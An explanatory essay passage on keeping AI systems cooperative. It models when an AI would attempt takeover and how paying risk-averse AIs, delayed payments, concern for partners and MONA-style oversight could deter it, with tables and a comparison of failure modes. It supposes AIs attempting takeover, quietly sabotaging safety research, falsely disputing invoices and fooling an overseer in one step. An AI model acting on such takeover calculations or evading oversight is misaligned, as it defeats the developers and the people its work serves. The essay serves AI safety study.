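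Foresight alone supports cooperation only with partners who respond to what the AI does, but concern for the partner can support it even when the partner doesn't respond. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, so even a selfish planner cooperates first. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting twice earns 10 points and cooperating first earns 8, so a selfish planner defects in both rounds.

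This suggests extending the earlier test, in which some of the purchasing agent's suppliers could never discover a false dispute. The tester could vary how badly a false dispute would hurt these suppliers. If the agent is more honest when the harm would be greater, its honesty comes from concern, because foresight gives it no reason to be honest with suppliers who can't find out.

Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand, so their study doesn't show that training can instil concern. Concern limited to the partner can also harm outsiders. For example, two sellers who cared about each other's profits would have an extra reason to keep prices high.

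### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

None of this will stop a takeover by an AI whose training failed to give it the intended values, so Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers pay AI systems for their work, let them spend the money on whatever they value (after some vetting), and train them to care much less about each additional dollar. An AI trained this way would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

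The recommended utility function is called constant absolute risk aversion. For an AI with resources worth w dollars, it is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), with α = 0.01 as the example.

The AI's utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01x), so $100 gives it 63 per cent of all the utility it could ever have and $400 gives it 98 per cent. Owning the universe is worth 1. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability q and leave the AI with nothing if it failed. Attempting a takeover is then worth q. If the AI believes it will be paid with probability s, cooperating for x dollars is worth s(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI therefore prefers to cooperate if x is more than −100 × ln(1 − q/s).

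| Chance that takeover succeeds | Chance of being paid | Payment needed (rounded up) | Share of the universe a risk-neutral AI would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | $2 | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | $12 | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | $180 | 83% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | No sum is enough | All of it |

The fifth row is Forethought's own example. The outcome depends mostly on payment being more likely than a successful takeover, and much less on the size of the payment. An AI that was almost certain to win would still rebel.

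Risk aversion also removes one of the dangers of patience. In the earlier model of an AI under threat of shutdown, a sufficiently patient risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover even if it was very unlikely to succeed. Suppose the AI has the utility function above, doesn't discount, earns $10 a day, and has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down after each day. Its expected utility from cooperating is about 0.91, so it would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 91 per cent. Patience can't change this much, because the utility of a takeover can never exceed 1.

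### When the payment has to arrive

The AI's wealth in this proposal includes the present value of its future payments, so its discount rate determines how long developers can delay those payments. The next table shows how large the $394 payment would have to be if developers delayed it.

| Payment arrives in | AI that discounts by 10% a year | AI with γ = 0.99 per day |
|---|---|---|
| A month | $396 | $532 |
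| A year | $433 | About $15,400 |
| Five years | $633 | About $36 billion |

The second AI has an effective horizon of 100 days, and no developer could credibly promise it the sum in the last row. A regular wage is much less sensitive to the AI's horizon. Forethought calculates that the first AI would need about 10 cents a day. The second values a permanent daily wage at 100 times the daily amount, so it would need about $4 a day, which is still cheap for the work of a capable AI.

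Impatience weakens the appeal of takeover less. The second AI would value $633 in five years at less than a thousandth of a cent today, but it would value $100 trillion in five years at about $1 million, which still gives it practically all the utility it can get. An AI would have to be far more impatient than this for the delay to deter it from a five-year takeover plan.

Developers have good reasons to delay paying an AI. If it does safety research, for example, people may be unable to judge for years whether it did its best or quietly sabotaged the work. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes donating the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of it until people could use better tools to establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research acknowledges that this fails if the AI strongly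 prefers to have its resources now. Delayed payments therefore don't entirely replace a long horizon, because they depend on the same far-sightedness that developers hoped would make the AI fear retaliation.

Training for risk aversion may even make an AI less patient. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character in plain language and trained four open models to behave like it. After training, all four were more inclined to choose immediate rewards on a standard set of questions. Such answers are weak evidence, but the shift was consistent, and it could make a promise of payment in five years less effective.

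### Whether risk aversion can be trained, and how it goes wrong

The leading models are already somewhat risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent at $10 million, and the other two frontier models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. Cheap deals would require far more risk aversion than this. An AI with Forethought's example utility function, by contrast, would accept a guaranteed $70 instead of an even chance of $20 million or nothing.

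Dhoot and colleagues got much closer to the target with training. They trained models on open-ended situations, and the models became more risk-averse on a test made of menus of numbered gambles, which the training had not included. The researchers then changed the test's format in four ways, such as hiding the decision inside a larger task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. Across these formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for Qwen models trained directly on the menus. For the two Gemma models, training on the menus worked as well or better.

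Too much risk aversion causes a different kind of defection. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but if α is above about 0.07 it steals, because the chance of getting something then matters more than the amount. The character-trained version of the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to check for this. A purchasing agent that would never risk trying to take over the world might still regularly cheat its suppliers by disputing correct invoices, because each dispute offers a small, nearly certain gain.

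Nobody can safely test whether risk aversion holds when a real takeover is possible. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, but admits that this would still be far below the stakes of a takeover. It sees reason for optimism because AIs with a wide range of risk aversion and goals would cooperate. In the deal where the example AI would cooperate for $394, an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would do so for about $3.9 million, even if its goals were wrong in almost any other respect.

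The AI must also believe the offer. Developers control nearly everything it reads and regularly put invented scenarios in its prompts, so it has reason to doubt any promise. Small payments help because developers can make them immediately and build a record of paying. Giving the AI legal rights to own property and enforce contracts would make the promise harder to break.

### What each method depends on

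| Method | Why the AI doesn't defect | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | Retaliation would lose it more later | A partner who can still punish it | The AI can escape punishment for good |
| MONA | The overseer marks the step down | An overseer who foresees the harm | Harm nobody predicts, or a single step that fools the overseer |
| Moral rewards | It has learned to avoid betrayal | A value that stays stable under temptation and further training | The model learns a different value from the one intended |
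| Concern for the partner | The partner's loss counts as its own | Stable concern, and partners who don't abuse it | Exploitation, or collusion against outsiders |
| Risk aversion with payments | It could lose a safe income | A credible payer who pays soon enough | Near-certain takeover, or small and safe thefts |

Some of these methods work against each other. If MONA produced an agent that cared only about the present step, neither a wage at the end of the day nor a threat from a supplier would influence it. A long horizon combines better with risk aversion, which limits what a patient AI could hope to gain from a takeover but leaves it willing to wait for payment.

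The methods also differ in whether they would still restrain an AI strong enough to ignore people. Such an AI would no longer have to fear punishment or depend on payment, and an overseer's marks would affect it only through habits it had already learned. A stable moral value would still restrain it, but developers have no reliable way to confirm beforehand that the AI has one. The purchasing agent is nowhere near that strong, so a developer could have an overseer mark down false disputes during training and keep using suppliers who check their accounts every week.
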